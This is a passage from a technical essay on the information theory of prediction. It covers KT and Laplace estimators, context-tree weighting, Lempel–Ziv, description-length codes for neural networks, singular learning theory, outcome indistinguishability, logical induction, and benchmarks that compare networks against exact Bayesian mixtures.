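|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/6 | 5/8 | 7/10 | 3/4 | 3/14 | 11/16 |
| Loss in bits | 1.00 | 0.42 | 2.58 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 2.22 | 0.54 |

The total loss is 8.37 bits. The best coin in hindsight gives a 1 with probability 3/4 and loses 6.49 bits, so the regret is 1.88 bits, compared with ½·log₂ 8 = 1.5. In general, the regret over n flips is at most ½·log₂ n + 1 bits, which is about 11 bits for a million flips. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) states this bound per symbol.

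Without the added ½, a predictor that used the raw frequencies would give the first 0 in this string a probability of zero and incur an infinite loss, as Merhav and Feder point out. Laplace's older rule adds 1 to each count, which corresponds to a uniform prior. On a million 1s in a row, Laplace's rule loses 19.9 bits and the KT rule 10.8.

### Why each parameter costs half a log n

Suppose we know in advance how a million flips of a nearly fair coin will turn out, and want to tell someone which bias to use for predicting them. If we round the bias to the nearest thousandth, there are about 1,000 possible values, so naming one takes 10 bits. The rounding error is at most 0.0005, which adds at most 0.7 bits to the loss over the whole sequence. Rounding to the nearest hundredth would shorten the description by 3.3 bits but could add 72 bits of loss. Rounding to the nearest ten-thousandth would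 add 3.3 bits to the description and reduce the loss by less than one bit.

The best spacing is therefore about 1/√n, which is also about how precisely a coin's bias can be estimated from n flips. There are about √n values at that spacing, so specifying one takes about ½·log₂ n bits. With k parameters the total is about (k/2)·log₂ n. The KT rule doesn't encode a bias, but it uses about the same number of extra bits while it learns.

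In 1984, Jorma Rissanen proved that no predictor can do much better. For a smooth family with k parameters and any ε > 0, every predictor has a redundancy of at least (1 − ε)·(k/2)·log₂ n, except on a share of the parameter space that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Some exceptions are unavoidable. A predictor that gives a weight of ½ to the fair coin and ½ to the KT rule loses at most 1 bit more than a predictor that knows the coin is fair, however long the sequence, and at most 1 bit more than the KT rule on everything else. The same method works for any list of chosen biases, but a list covers almost none of the possible values.

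Merhav and Feder describe a generalization to classes without parameters. For most sources in such a class, a predictor that doesn't know the source needs about as many extra bits as the logarithm of the number of sources that can be distinguished from n symbols.

Clarke and Barron worked out the next term in 1990. For a mixture with prior density w, the redundancy on the source with parameters θ approaches

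(k/2)·log₂(n/2πe) + ½·log₂ det I(θ) + log₂(1/w(θ)).

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the source's probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. For a coin with bias p, it is 1/(p(1 − p)). The KT prior makes the last two terms add up to log₂ π for every bias strictly between 0 and 1, so the redundancy is about ½·log₂ n − 0.4, or 9.6 bits for a million flips. Over the same number of flips, Laplace's rule has a redundancy of 8.9 bits on a fair coin but 11.2 on a coin that gives a 1 1% of the time. The choice of prior changes the constant but not the log n term.

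### A Markov model of order 10

In a binary Markov model of order 10, the probability of the next symbol depends on the last ten. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible contexts, each with its own probability of a 1, so k is 1,024. We can run a separate KT rule in each context. At a million symbols, the half-k-log-n cost is 512 × 19.9, or about 10,200 bits, which is 0.01 bits per symbol.

This figure is too high because it leaves out the constant. If all contexts are equally common, each occurs about 1,000 times, so its coin adds about 4.6 bits instead of 10, for a total of about 4,700 bits. In Clarke and Barron's formula, the correction comes from the Fisher information, which is small for a parameter that affects only one symbol in a thousand.

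Longer contexts soon become useless. At order 20 there are about a million parameters, and most contexts occur once or never. The formula gives about 10 million bits, but guessing 50–50 every time would lose only one million.

Choosing the order in advance is therefore risky. A source in which each symbol depends only on the previous two has four parameters and should require about 40 extra bits, but the order-10 predictor would usually use thousands.

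### Context-tree weighting

Context-tree weighting, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, avoids this choice by mixing over all tree models up to a chosen depth D. In a tree model, the length of the relevant context can vary. For example, a 1 might be enough context by itself, while after a 0 the symbol before it also matters. That model has three contexts instead of the four in an ordinary Markov model of order 2. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) calls the method a "double mixture", over the trees and over the bias of the coin in each context.

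There are about 10^181 trees of depth up to 10, so no one could run them separately. The method uses the fact that different trees share most of their parts. It keeps a node for every context s of up to D symbols, and each node stores the probability KT(s) that the KT rule gives to the symbols that have followed s. The nodes are then combined from the deepest upwards:

W(s) = KT(s) if s has length D,
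W(s) = ½·KT(s) + ½·W(0s)·W(1s) otherwise.

Here 0s and 1s are the contexts that extend s one symbol further back. Half the weight goes to treating s as a single context and half to splitting it. The value at the root, where the context is empty, is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

The string 01010101 has four 0s and four 1s, so the KT rule without context loses 9.9 bits on it, compared with 8 bits for assigning each symbol probability 1/2. If a 1 precedes the string, every 0 follows a 1 and every 1 follows a 0, so separate KT rules for the two contexts lose only 1.9 bits each. The depth-1 mixture loses 4.7 bits in total, about one bit more than the model that always uses the previous symbol.

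A new symbol changes only the nodes for the contexts that end at the current position. There are D + 1 of them, so a depth of 10 takes 11 updates per symbol. For a tree with m contexts, the mixture's regret against the best coins for that tree is at most

(m/2)·log₂(n/m) + 3m − 1 bits.

The KT rules account for the first term and m of the remaining bits. The other 2m − 1 bits describe the tree, one for each decision to stop or split. With three contexts and a million symbols, the bound is 36 bits. If a source needs all 1,024 contexts of length 10, the mixture loses at most 1,023 bits more than a predictor that used them all from the start.

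These constants are small enough for the guarantees to be useful on real sequences, so the method is a natural standard for testing networks on synthetic tree sources. *Estimating the entropy of binary time series* (2008) uses the method's loss to estimate a source's entropy, because the method can handle much longer contexts than counting blocks of symbols can.

### Lempel–Ziv compression

Tree models still exclude many sources. In 1978, Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel published a compressor with a much broader guarantee. It cuts the sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that is not already a phrase, and encodes each phrase as the number of an earlier phrase plus one new symbol. For any source whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in any long enough sample (a stationary ergodic source), its bits per symbol approach the lowest average any predictor can reach. In the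 long run, no compressor with a fixed number of internal states does better on any individual sequence.

The Lempel–Ziv code converges slowly. It splits a million 0s into about 1,414 phrases (0, 00, 000 and so on) and takes about 15,000 bits, compared with 11 for the KT rule. On random coin flips, its excess per symbol shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, compared with (log n)/n for the KT rule. Halving the Lempel–Ziv excess per symbol therefore requires squaring the length, for instance from a million symbols to a trillion.

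A better algorithm could improve these rates for simple sources, but not for the whole class of stationary ergodic sources. Merhav and Feder note that no predictor has a redundancy bound that holds uniformly over this class, so convergence is arbitrarily slow for some sources.

### Which mixtures have a formula

*Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) gives the KT rule for an alphabet of A symbols, which adds ½ to each symbol's count and A/2 to the total. Gaussian sources with an unknown mean also have a simple mixture, because a Gaussian prior on the mean gives Gaussian predictions. Merhav and Feder explain that the same idea works for exponential families, which include most textbook distributions. Since the prior hardly affects the loss, we can pick one that makes the integral easy. *Partition Tree Weighting* (2012) handles sources that change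 abruptly at unknown times, with about log n updates per symbol.

For hidden Markov models and neural networks, no such formula exists. An efficient algorithm for computing a mixture over all hidden Markov models, with a prior that gives none of them negligible weight, would also learn the noisy parities of the previous section, so no such algorithm exists if those are hard to learn. The alternative is a plug-in predictor, which fits one set of parameters to the past and predicts with it. Training a network does this, but Merhav and Feder call the approach a heuristic without a general theoretical justification.

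### Where counting parameters fails

For a network with 10 million weights that learns to label the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST training set, the formula gives 5 million × log₂ 60,000, or about 80 million bits. Giving each of the ten possible labels a probability of 1/10 takes only 199,000 bits in total. If the formula applied, the network would need about 400 times as many bits as guessing, yet such networks label new digits almost perfectly.

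*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) lists the assumptions behind the formula. Different parameters must define different sources, the data must come from one of those sources, and training must use all k dimensions. Neural networks usually satisfy none of these. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. The formula also describes the limit of long sequences, but here there are 167 weights for each image.

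### Prequential codes

One solution is to measure the cost with a prequential code instead of deriving it. The sender encodes the first block of labels with equal probabilities, trains the network on that block, uses the trained network to encode the second block, retrains on both, and so on. The receiver already has the images and repeats the same training with the same random numbers, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the weights. The total code length is the log loss of a predictor that learns as it goes.

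Blier and Ollivier compared this with other codes for the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. The variational code in the table approximates a mixture over the weights using a separate bell curve for each weight.

| Code | MNIST, bits | CIFAR-10, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Compressed weights, without the labels | over 400,000 | over 14 million |
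| Variational | 22,000–24,000 | 89,000 |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 45,300 |

The best prequential codes came from networks with 99.5% test accuracy on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. Random labels are incompressible. A large network can memorize them perfectly, but what it learns from one block doesn't help it predict the labels in the next.

The errors a network makes while it has little data add to the length of its prequential code. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than equal probabilities did after 1,000 images, but its total code was longer than the equal-probability code until 5,000 images. Switching between simpler and larger models during the sequence reduces this added length.

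Subtracting the final network's loss on the same data gives an estimate of how much the network has learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this as the area between the loss curve and its final level. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a related quantity that subtracts the loss on test data instead.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the expected difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code based on how often training produces them. The proof assumes that the network gives the true labels at least as much probability as someone could who knew the inputs, the final weights and how training works. If different labels always led to different weights, that person could identify the labels with certainty, so the network would have to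 predict every label perfectly. The researchers cannot directly check this assumption.

Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training loss and test loss. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.25.

For language models, even the prequential code is far too long as a description of the model, because it has to encode the exact training text, including everything unpredictable in it. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, trained networks with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens and found that the prequential code was longer than the raw 32-bit weights. Their alternative describes a "student" network that trains on its own samples:

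1. The sender and receiver each have a copy of the student and use shared random numbers to generate the same numbered list of possible training batches.
2. The sender also has a "teacher" network trained on real data, and picks a batch in such a way that the choices follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the batch's number. This takes about as many bits as the student's redundancy on data from the teacher, plus a small overhead.
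4. Both copies of the student train on the batch, and the process repeats.

If the student already agrees with the teacher, a batch adds almost nothing to the code's length, however unpredictable its text. The codes come to about 1 bit per weight for language models trained with a typical balance of model size and data. At equal loss, larger networks had shorter codes, although they had up to a hundred times as many weights as the smallest. This is the opposite of what one would expect from counting parameters. The code describes the student, not the original network. Transmitting a batch that takes B bits would mean searching about 2^B candidates, so the researchers calculate the code's length without building it.

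### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses both codes to estimate epiplexity, the length of the efficient program that gives the shortest total description of the data. The expected log loss under that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part of that description that looks random to an observer with limited time.

The estimates distinguish data that have the same ordinary entropy. The researchers trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, simple rules that repeatedly update a row of cells. One rule produced easily predictable patterns, with low entropy and low epiplexity. Another produced output that the models couldn't predict at all, which had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A third produced moving patterns that the models learned slowly, which had high epiplexity. With the same computing budget for each kind of data, English text had more epiplexity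 than chess games, and chess games had more than images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail.

The order of the data matters too. Models that saw a chess game's final position before its moves had higher loss and epiplexity than models that saw the moves first, and were better at judging positions afterwards.

These results help explain why a fixed k fails. In a parametric family, the excess loss on the nth symbol is about 0.72·k/n bits, which adds up to (k/2)·log₂ n. In scaling laws fitted to large networks, the excess due to limited data falls much more slowly, as n^−β with β below 1. The area between the loss curve and the final loss then grows as n^(1−β). If β is 0.3, going from a billion symbols to ten billion multiplies this area by five, whereas (k/2)·log₂ n would rise by 11%. A network trained on more text keeps learning new structure, as if k were growing.

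These measurements go beyond what has been proved. Assuming one-way functions exist, the paper proves that some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, a bound far below a power law. The prequential estimate is a heuristic, since it subtracts one upper bound from another. The requential estimate is rigorous as a code length but takes two to ten times as long to compute, and a better code could lower it.

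### Singular learning theory

The other fix is to keep the mixture and correct the formula. Let V(ε) be the share of the prior on parameters whose expected excess loss is at most ε bits per symbol. By the dominance argument, the mixture's redundancy is at most log₂(1/V(ε)) + nε. Setting ε to 1/n makes the last term 1 bit, so the bound then depends only on how much prior weight falls on parameters with expected excess loss of at most 1/n bits per symbol.

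In an ordinary family, the excess loss grows with the square of the distance from the true parameters. The good parameters fill a k-dimensional ball with a radius proportional to √ε and a volume proportional to ε^(k/2), which gives (k/2)·log₂ n again. But suppose a model has two weights, a and b, between −1 and 1, only their product affects the predictions, and the excess loss is a²b² bits. If either weight is close to zero, the other hardly matters. At ε = 10^−6, the good parameters fill 0.8% of the square, so log₂(1/V) is 7 bits. If the excess loss were a² + b², log₂(1/V) would be 20 bits.

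Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such cases. V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, and the mixture's cost is λ·log₂ n plus smaller terms. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ is below k/2 whenever a whole curve or surface of parameters is optimal.

λ can be much smaller than half the parameter count. Suppose a network with one input, 100 hidden tanh units, one output and 200 weights is trained on outputs that are pure noise. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a formula that, for this network, adds the powers in the series for tanh (1, 3, 5 and so on) until they total 100, the number of input weights. This takes exactly ten powers, and λ is half that number, or 5, whereas parameter counting gives 100. At a million data points, the extra code length is about 100 bits instead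 of 2,000. The formula agrees with known exact values for networks with one input, but it is only an upper bound for several inputs. For most other networks, no one knows the exact value of λ.

This doesn't contradict Rissanen's lower bound, which allows exceptions. If the source is a tanh network that needs all 100 units, λ is normally k/2. When the source is simpler than the network, λ falls below k/2, so counting parameters overestimates it.

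Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the coefficient to Solomonoff's predictor M. They build a program that draws parameters from the prior and then prints data, fixing the parameters more precisely as it goes. The rounding error in the log loss at step t is at most 1/t², so the total error stays below 2.4 bits. M dominates this program, so M's loss also exceeds that of the best parameters by at most about λ·log₂ n bits, plus a constant for describing the model. This is only an upper limit, since the data may have a shorter description outside the family.

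These results apply to the mixture, while real networks learn by gradient descent. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the theory to study networks that first memorize their training data and generalize much later. Between two solutions with similar training loss, the mixture eventually gives more weight to the one with the smaller λ. According to *Math for AI safety*, whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds is a central open question.

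If λ is small, many nearby weights work equally well, so rounding the weights should do little harm. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, using Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5, then compared the number of levels needed at that point with an estimate of λ. The relationship was nearly linear over a wide range of training checkpoints (R² = 0.98).

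This supports λ as a measure of complexity but tests the formula only loosely. The theory predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, and it applies to very small increases in loss. The researchers also excluded some checkpoints from the fit. They warn that estimates of λ depend on the estimation method's settings and probably differ from the true values, which no one knows for large transformers. The theory therefore can't yet give a loss bound for a particular language model.

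## Judging a predictor by efficient tests instead of by dominance

No efficient predictor can dominate every efficiently computable source. Under a weaker standard, a predictor passes if no test with limited computing power can detect that its forecasts are wrong. For any source and any fixed test size, some predictor of moderate size passes, although finding it may be hard.

### What it means to pass

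*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a standard for predictors of outcomes that are either 0 or 1. The predictor gives each case a probability that its outcome is 1. In sequence prediction, a case is the past and the outcome is the next symbol. A test takes a case and an outcome, then accepts or rejects. Its advantage is the difference between its probability of accepting the real outcome and its probability of accepting a simulated outcome drawn from the forecast, averaged over cases. The predictor passes at level ε if no test in a chosen class has an advantage above ε. For a predictor to pass at ε = 0.01, a test that accepts 30% of real outcomes must accept between 29% and 31% of simulated ones.

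Suppose half of all patients with an illness will survive, and no efficient algorithm can predict better than chance which ones. A forecast of 50% for everyone then passes every efficient test, even if each patient's fate is already determined. For the same reason, 50–50 forecasts pass every efficient test on a pseudorandom generator's output, even though their log loss is far above the ideal.

Conversely, a small redundancy guarantees that a predictor passes. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that a test examining k symbols at a time in a sequence of n has an advantage of at most √(kD/2n), where D is the redundancy in natural-log units. If the redundancy is 10 bits over a million symbols, a test that examines 100 symbols at a time has an advantage of at most 1.9%, even with unlimited computing time.

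### Correcting the forecast until it passes

A simple procedure produces a predictor that passes. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, developed it for imitating an arbitrary function, however complicated. The version for forecasts by Dwork and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with a forecast of 1/2 for every case.
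2. Look for a test with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Suppose the test accepts real outcomes more often than simulated ones. Wherever it would accept a 1 but not a 0, raise the forecast by half the advantage. Wherever it would accept a 0 but not a 1, lower the forecast by the same amount. If the test accepts real outcomes less often, do the opposite. Keep all forecasts between 0 and 1.
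4. Go back to step 2.

For example, suppose half of all days are cloudy and it rains on 80% of those. If the forecast for rain on cloudy days is 50%, a test that accepts cloudy days with rain accepts 40% of real cases but only 25% of simulated ones. Its advantage is 0.15, so the first correction raises the forecast to 57.5%. Each correction removes a quarter of the remaining error, so after ten corrections the forecast is 78.3% and the test's advantage is below 0.01.

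The number of corrections is limited because each one reduces the squared error, the average of (p* − p)², where p* is the true probability and p the forecast. Let δ be 1 where the test accepts only a 1, −1 where it accepts only a 0, and 0 where its verdict doesn't depend on the outcome. The advantage Δ, counted as negative if the test favors simulated outcomes, is the average of (p* − p)·δ. After a correction,

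new squared error = average of (p* − p − ½Δδ)²
≤ old squared error − Δ² + ¼Δ².

Every correction therefore lowers the squared error by at least ¾ε². Limiting forecasts to the range from 0 to 1 never moves them further from p*. Since the squared error is between 0 and 1, there are at most 4/(3ε²) corrections, or 13,333 for ε = 0.01. A starting forecast of 1/2 is off by at most 1/2, so the squared error starts at 1/4 or less, which reduces the limit to 3,333 corrections for the same ε.

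The simplest version, by Trevisan and colleagues, always uses a step of size ε and needs at most 1/ε² corrections, or 10,000 when ε is 0.01, but its values can leave the allowed range. None of these limits depends on how complicated the source is or how many tests there are.

### How large the predictor becomes

Each correction adds two copies of a test to the predictor. If the tests are circuits of 1,000 gates, 3,300 corrections produce a predictor of about 7 million gates, plus some for arithmetic. So the predictor is much larger than the tests it passes.

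Some of this difference in size is unavoidable. Trevisan and colleagues choose a function that no circuit of S gates can guess correctly more than 55% of the time, but that a somewhat larger circuit can compute. Any predictor of S gates will fail a test that computes this function. Like the earlier diagonal argument, this shows that no predictor can pass every test moderately larger than itself.

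In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) partly avoid the problem by choosing the size limit for the tests to suit the function being imitated. They prove that, for every function with random 0-or-1 outputs, some polynomial-size circuit passes even tests polynomially larger than itself. The result holds for a constant ε, such as 0.01, but not for one that shrinks as the inputs grow.

The size also depends on what information the tests can access. In Dwork and colleagues' table, s is the number of gates in a test and d is the number of bits that describe a case.

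| What a test can see | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|
| The case and its outcome | O(s/ε²) |
| Also the forecast for that case | O(s/ε²) |
| Also the forecasts for q other cases of its choice | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| The predictor's complete code (polynomial-size tests) | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

In the third row, each correction may have to include many copies of the previous predictor. With ε = 0.1 and ten queries, 33 corrections could multiply the predictor's size by more than 10^43. If known algorithms for a standard counting problem on graphs are close to optimal, a predictor that passes such tests may need far more time than the tests do. The researchers conclude that auditors of risk scores should be able to query the algorithm, because past forecasts alone allow only weaker tests.

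### Multicalibration and the search for failed tests

A predictor is calibrated if about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% have the outcome 1, and likewise for other probabilities. Multicalibration requires this within every group on a chosen list. It corresponds to passing tests that accept when the case belongs to group S, the forecast is v and the outcome is 1. The advantage of such a test is the share of all cases that are in S and have forecast v, multiplied by the calibration error among those cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration is equivalent to passing tests that take the forecast as an input, with some loss in the error levels.

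Detecting errors in small groups requires a small ε. Suppose a group contains 10% of all patients, and a fifth of its patients receive a forecast of 70% when their true survival rate is 60%. The test's advantage is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so a predictor could pass at ε = 0.01 with this error uncorrected. Lowering ε to 0.002 raises the limit on corrections from about 3,300 to 83,000.

Counting corrections leaves out the work of finding each failed test. The obvious method is to try every test on the list, which is about 10^30 tests if we allow every program of up to 100 bits. A faster method would have to learn a function that correlates with the forecast's errors, so the earlier hardness results apply. In the noisy parity example, 50–50 forecasts fail the test of whether the label matches the parity of the ten secret bits. This test accepts 90% of real labels and 50% of simulated ones, but finding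 it requires finding the secret bits.

### Logical induction

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoners, have used efficient tests to define good forecasts for mathematical questions. The answers are already fixed, but working them out may take too long. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if it is true, and a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow process publishes more proved theorems each day, and the forecaster tries to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

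Traders take the place of tests. On day n, a trader has a number of steps polynomial in n to choose a strategy for buying and selling shares. The trades must vary continuously with the prices, or the market might have no stable prices. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

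Suppose the statement for day n is that the digit of π at position 2ⁿ is a 7, and that no polynomial-time method can predict these digits better than chance. The price must then approach 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could repeatedly sell a share and wait for the proof before selling the next, gaining 5 cents per share on average.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that computes such prices, and prove that its limiting probabilities dominate Solomonoff's predictor M. They describe the algorithm as inefficient in its use of resources and "ultimately impractical". No logical inductor can run in polynomial time, by a version of the diagonal argument. If one did, a trader could calculate in advance the price of a statement that is true exactly when that price is below 50 cents, and gain at least 50 cents on every share. The algorithm's guarantees are asymptotic,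 with poor bounds on how fast the prices converge, so they don't limit the error on any particular day.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) considers questions drawn at random from a known distribution, such as whether the number on a license plate, 7614829, is prime. About one number in 16 of that size is prime, and quick checks show that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to about 24%. The number is actually 271 × 28,099, so it isn't prime. An estimator is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably lower average squared error. If the question is about a bit that a one-way function hides, always answering 1/2 can be optimal.

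Optimality in this sense is closely related to passing efficient tests. If an estimator's errors have correlation c with an efficient function whose values lie between −1 and 1, adding c times that function to the estimator lowers its squared error by at least c². An estimator within 0.0001 of the lowest achievable squared error therefore has no such correlation above 0.01. Kosoy also proves that, under some conditions, optimal estimators are calibrated.

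Optimal estimators exist for every problem if the program may receive a short advice string for each input size, but the advice may be impossible to compute. They also exist without advice if an efficient program can generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of the answers. Kosoy generates L⁴ of these examples, runs every program of up to L bits on them for a limited time, and uses the program with the lowest squared error. For L = 30, this takes 810,000 examples and about 10¹⁵ program runs. To keep the running time polynomial, L can grow only logarithmically, so longer programs are included only later, as in the time-limited mixture.

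Kosoy's existence theorems are compatible with the diagonal argument because the definition counts any improvement in error that comes from polynomially more resources as asymptotically small. The guarantee again gives no error bound for questions of a particular size.

Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer. Then for each size, either "always yes" or "always no" is perfect. An optimal estimator has to perform as well as both, so it must be nearly perfect, which is impossible if the answers are too hard to compute.

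### Next-token training

The correction procedure needs an explicit test at every step, but ordinary training may make the same corrections without one. Cao and Vempala prove a result of this kind for recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a text one token at a time and keep a memory of earlier tokens. The tests in this result are RNNs of up to ℓ nodes that take as input the text so far and the next k tokens, which come from either the real text or the model.

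If such a test has advantage a, we can improve the model by lowering the probability of continuations that the test flags as artificial. This lowers the average loss by at least a²/4k per token, in natural-log units, and makes the model only slightly larger. So if the best model of one size is almost as good as the best model of the next size up, no small test can have a large advantage against the smaller model.

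The theorem applies this idea to a model of random size, drawn from a suitable range. We train it and a slightly larger model, each to the lowest loss possible under its size and time limits. With probability at least 0.9, the larger model improves the loss by less than ε²/4k, in which case the first model passes every test at level ε. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that threshold is 0.00036 bits per token. The improvement can exceed it at only a few sizes, because the smallest model's loss is finite and each such improvement removes part of it.

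The model has at most about (k²/ε⁴)·(ℓ + k) nodes, however long the documents are. For the values above and tests of 1,000 nodes, that is about a billion nodes, ignoring constants. But each node may need to store about 10 million bits, and the running time may be about 10^4010 times that of the tests. Cao and Vempala think the exponential time is unavoidable for some sources. For example, if a text lists large numbers with their prime factors, a small test can check each factorization, so a model that passes the test has to factor the numbers.

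The theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible expected loss at each size, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. The paper also leaves open how much training text the result requires.

### Verifying a distribution from samples

Another limit applies when we have only samples from a model. Suppose we know the source and want to check whether the samples come from it. Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States*, require a verifier to accept independent samples from the source. It must also reject, with noticeable probability, samples from any efficient program whose distribution is far from the source's, even if those samples depend on one another.

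Efficient verifiers exist for all samplable sources if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Here, one-way functions need to be secure only at infinitely many input lengths. If one-way functions do exist, verification fails for every samplable source whose entropy is at least some fixed power of n. A cheating program can run the source's own sampler with pseudorandom bits instead of truly random ones. Its output then comes from a much smaller set of strings, but no efficient verifier can detect the difference.

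A polynomial number of samples is enough if the verifier may run slowly, because it only has to catch efficient programs, so the number of samples isn't the obstacle. If the verifier had to catch every possible distribution over n-bit strings, it could need about 2^(n/2) samples, which is about 10^15 for n = 100.

This limit matters less for networks that output probabilities. If we can also calculate the source's probabilities, we can estimate the redundancy directly by averaging the difference between the network's log loss and the source's over samples from the source.

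### Applying the standard to a neural network

If a network passes a class of tests, every property those tests can check occurs about as often in its output as in real text. One such property might be whether a bracket closes within ten tokens. Like the accuracy guarantee for the block algorithm, passing doesn't bound log loss, so two networks that pass may have very different losses.

A failed test provides firmer information, because the bound of √(kD/2n) can be rearranged to give a minimum redundancy. If a test has advantage a, the network's redundancy is at least 2a²/k per token, in natural-log units. Suppose a classifier sees the start of a real text, followed by ten tokens that are equally likely to come from the original or from the network. If it identifies their origin correctly 60% of the time, its advantage is 0.2. The network's redundancy is then at least about 0.0115 bits per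 token, or 11,500 bits over a million tokens. This method works on ordinary text, even though the source's own loss is unknown. It gives only a lower limit, since a better classifier might reveal a larger gap.

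## Measuring neural networks against a known best predictor on synthetic data

On real text, a classifier gives only a lower limit on a network's redundancy. If we generate the data ourselves, we can calculate how well the best possible predictor would do and measure in bits how far a network falls short of it. We can do this for families of data sources with a simple mixture formula, and for a few others where a computer can sum over every member.

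### The procedure

1. Choose a family of sources and a prior over them for which a computer can calculate the exact mixture.
2. Draw a source from the prior, draw a sequence from that source, and train the network to predict it. Repeat this with a new source for every sequence.
3. Freeze the network's weights and generate test sequences from new sources in the same way.
4. At each position, subtract the mixture's log loss from the network's, and average the difference over the test sequences.

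Since each source appears only once, the weights can store only what the sources share, namely the family and the prior. The network has to infer everything else from the earlier symbols of the current sequence, which researchers call in-context learning.

The average difference in step 4 is the network's gap. If we know the prior but not the source, the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol are correct, so no predictor has a lower expected loss. A clearly negative gap therefore points to a bug, or to test sources that don't follow the prior. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) score the network and the mixture on the same sequences, so that a few unusually hard sequences don't distort the comparison.

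No network can avoid the mixture's own redundancy on average, which makes the mixture a fairer benchmark than the informed predictor.

### One hundred coin flips

Suppose we draw each coin's bias from the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) prior and flip the coin 100 times. The KT rule is then the exact mixture. Its redundancy on a fair coin is about ½·log₂ 100 − 0.4 = 2.9 bits, which the network should approach. Its redundancy is 4.1 bits on a coin that always lands on the same side, and about 3.0 bits on average over the whole prior. If the network averages 3.3 bits, it is 0.3 bits worse than the KT rule over the 100 flips, or 0.003 bits per flip.

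The reference predictor has to match the training prior. For a network trained on uniformly distributed biases, the best predictor is Laplace's rule, which has an excess loss of 2.3 bits on a fair coin and 6.7 bits on a coin that always lands on the same side. If we trained this network perfectly, tested it on fair coins and compared it with the KT rule, it would seem to beat the best possible predictor by 0.6 bits.

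Feder and Urbanke trained two small transformers on flips of coins whose biases came from different priors. One prior included only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other was uniform from 0 to 1. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding difference between the exact Bayesian mixtures for the two priors was 2.290 bits.

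### Tree sources and formal languages

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used much broader families in *Learning Universal Predictors*, an influential early experiment of this kind. They trained three sizes each of RNNs, two kinds of RNN with added memory (a stack or a tape), LSTMs (RNNs with gates that control what they remember) and transformers. The recurrent networks had one to three layers of 16 to 128 units. The transformers had two to six layers and represented each symbol with 16 to 256 numbers. Training used 64 million sequences of 256 symbols, and each test used about 6,000 new sequences.

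The first data source was binary tree models with contexts of up to 24 symbols. Context-tree weighting computes the exact mixture over these models. The largest transformer matched its performance, and the largest LSTM came close. Plain RNNs and RNNs with a tape did worst.

These results held only at the training length of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256 and were often ten times worse than those of the other networks. The LSTMs performed best. Context-tree weighting is not tied to a training length, so a network can match it over 256 symbols without having learned a rule that works at any length.

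The second data source combined 15 tasks from the theory of formal languages, such as reversing a string, sorting digits and adding binary numbers. Each sequence was a series of questions and answers, and only the answers counted toward the score. The largest transformer clearly scored best. However, the networks were scored against the correct answers, which a predictor can't know until it has identified the task. The scores therefore rank the networks but don't show how close any of them came to the best possible predictor.

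### Random programs

The third data source was random programs in a language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The best predictor for such data is a version of Solomonoff's M with the same step limit. It is computable in principle, but a program can use up to 1,000 instructions, so there are about 10^845 possible programs.

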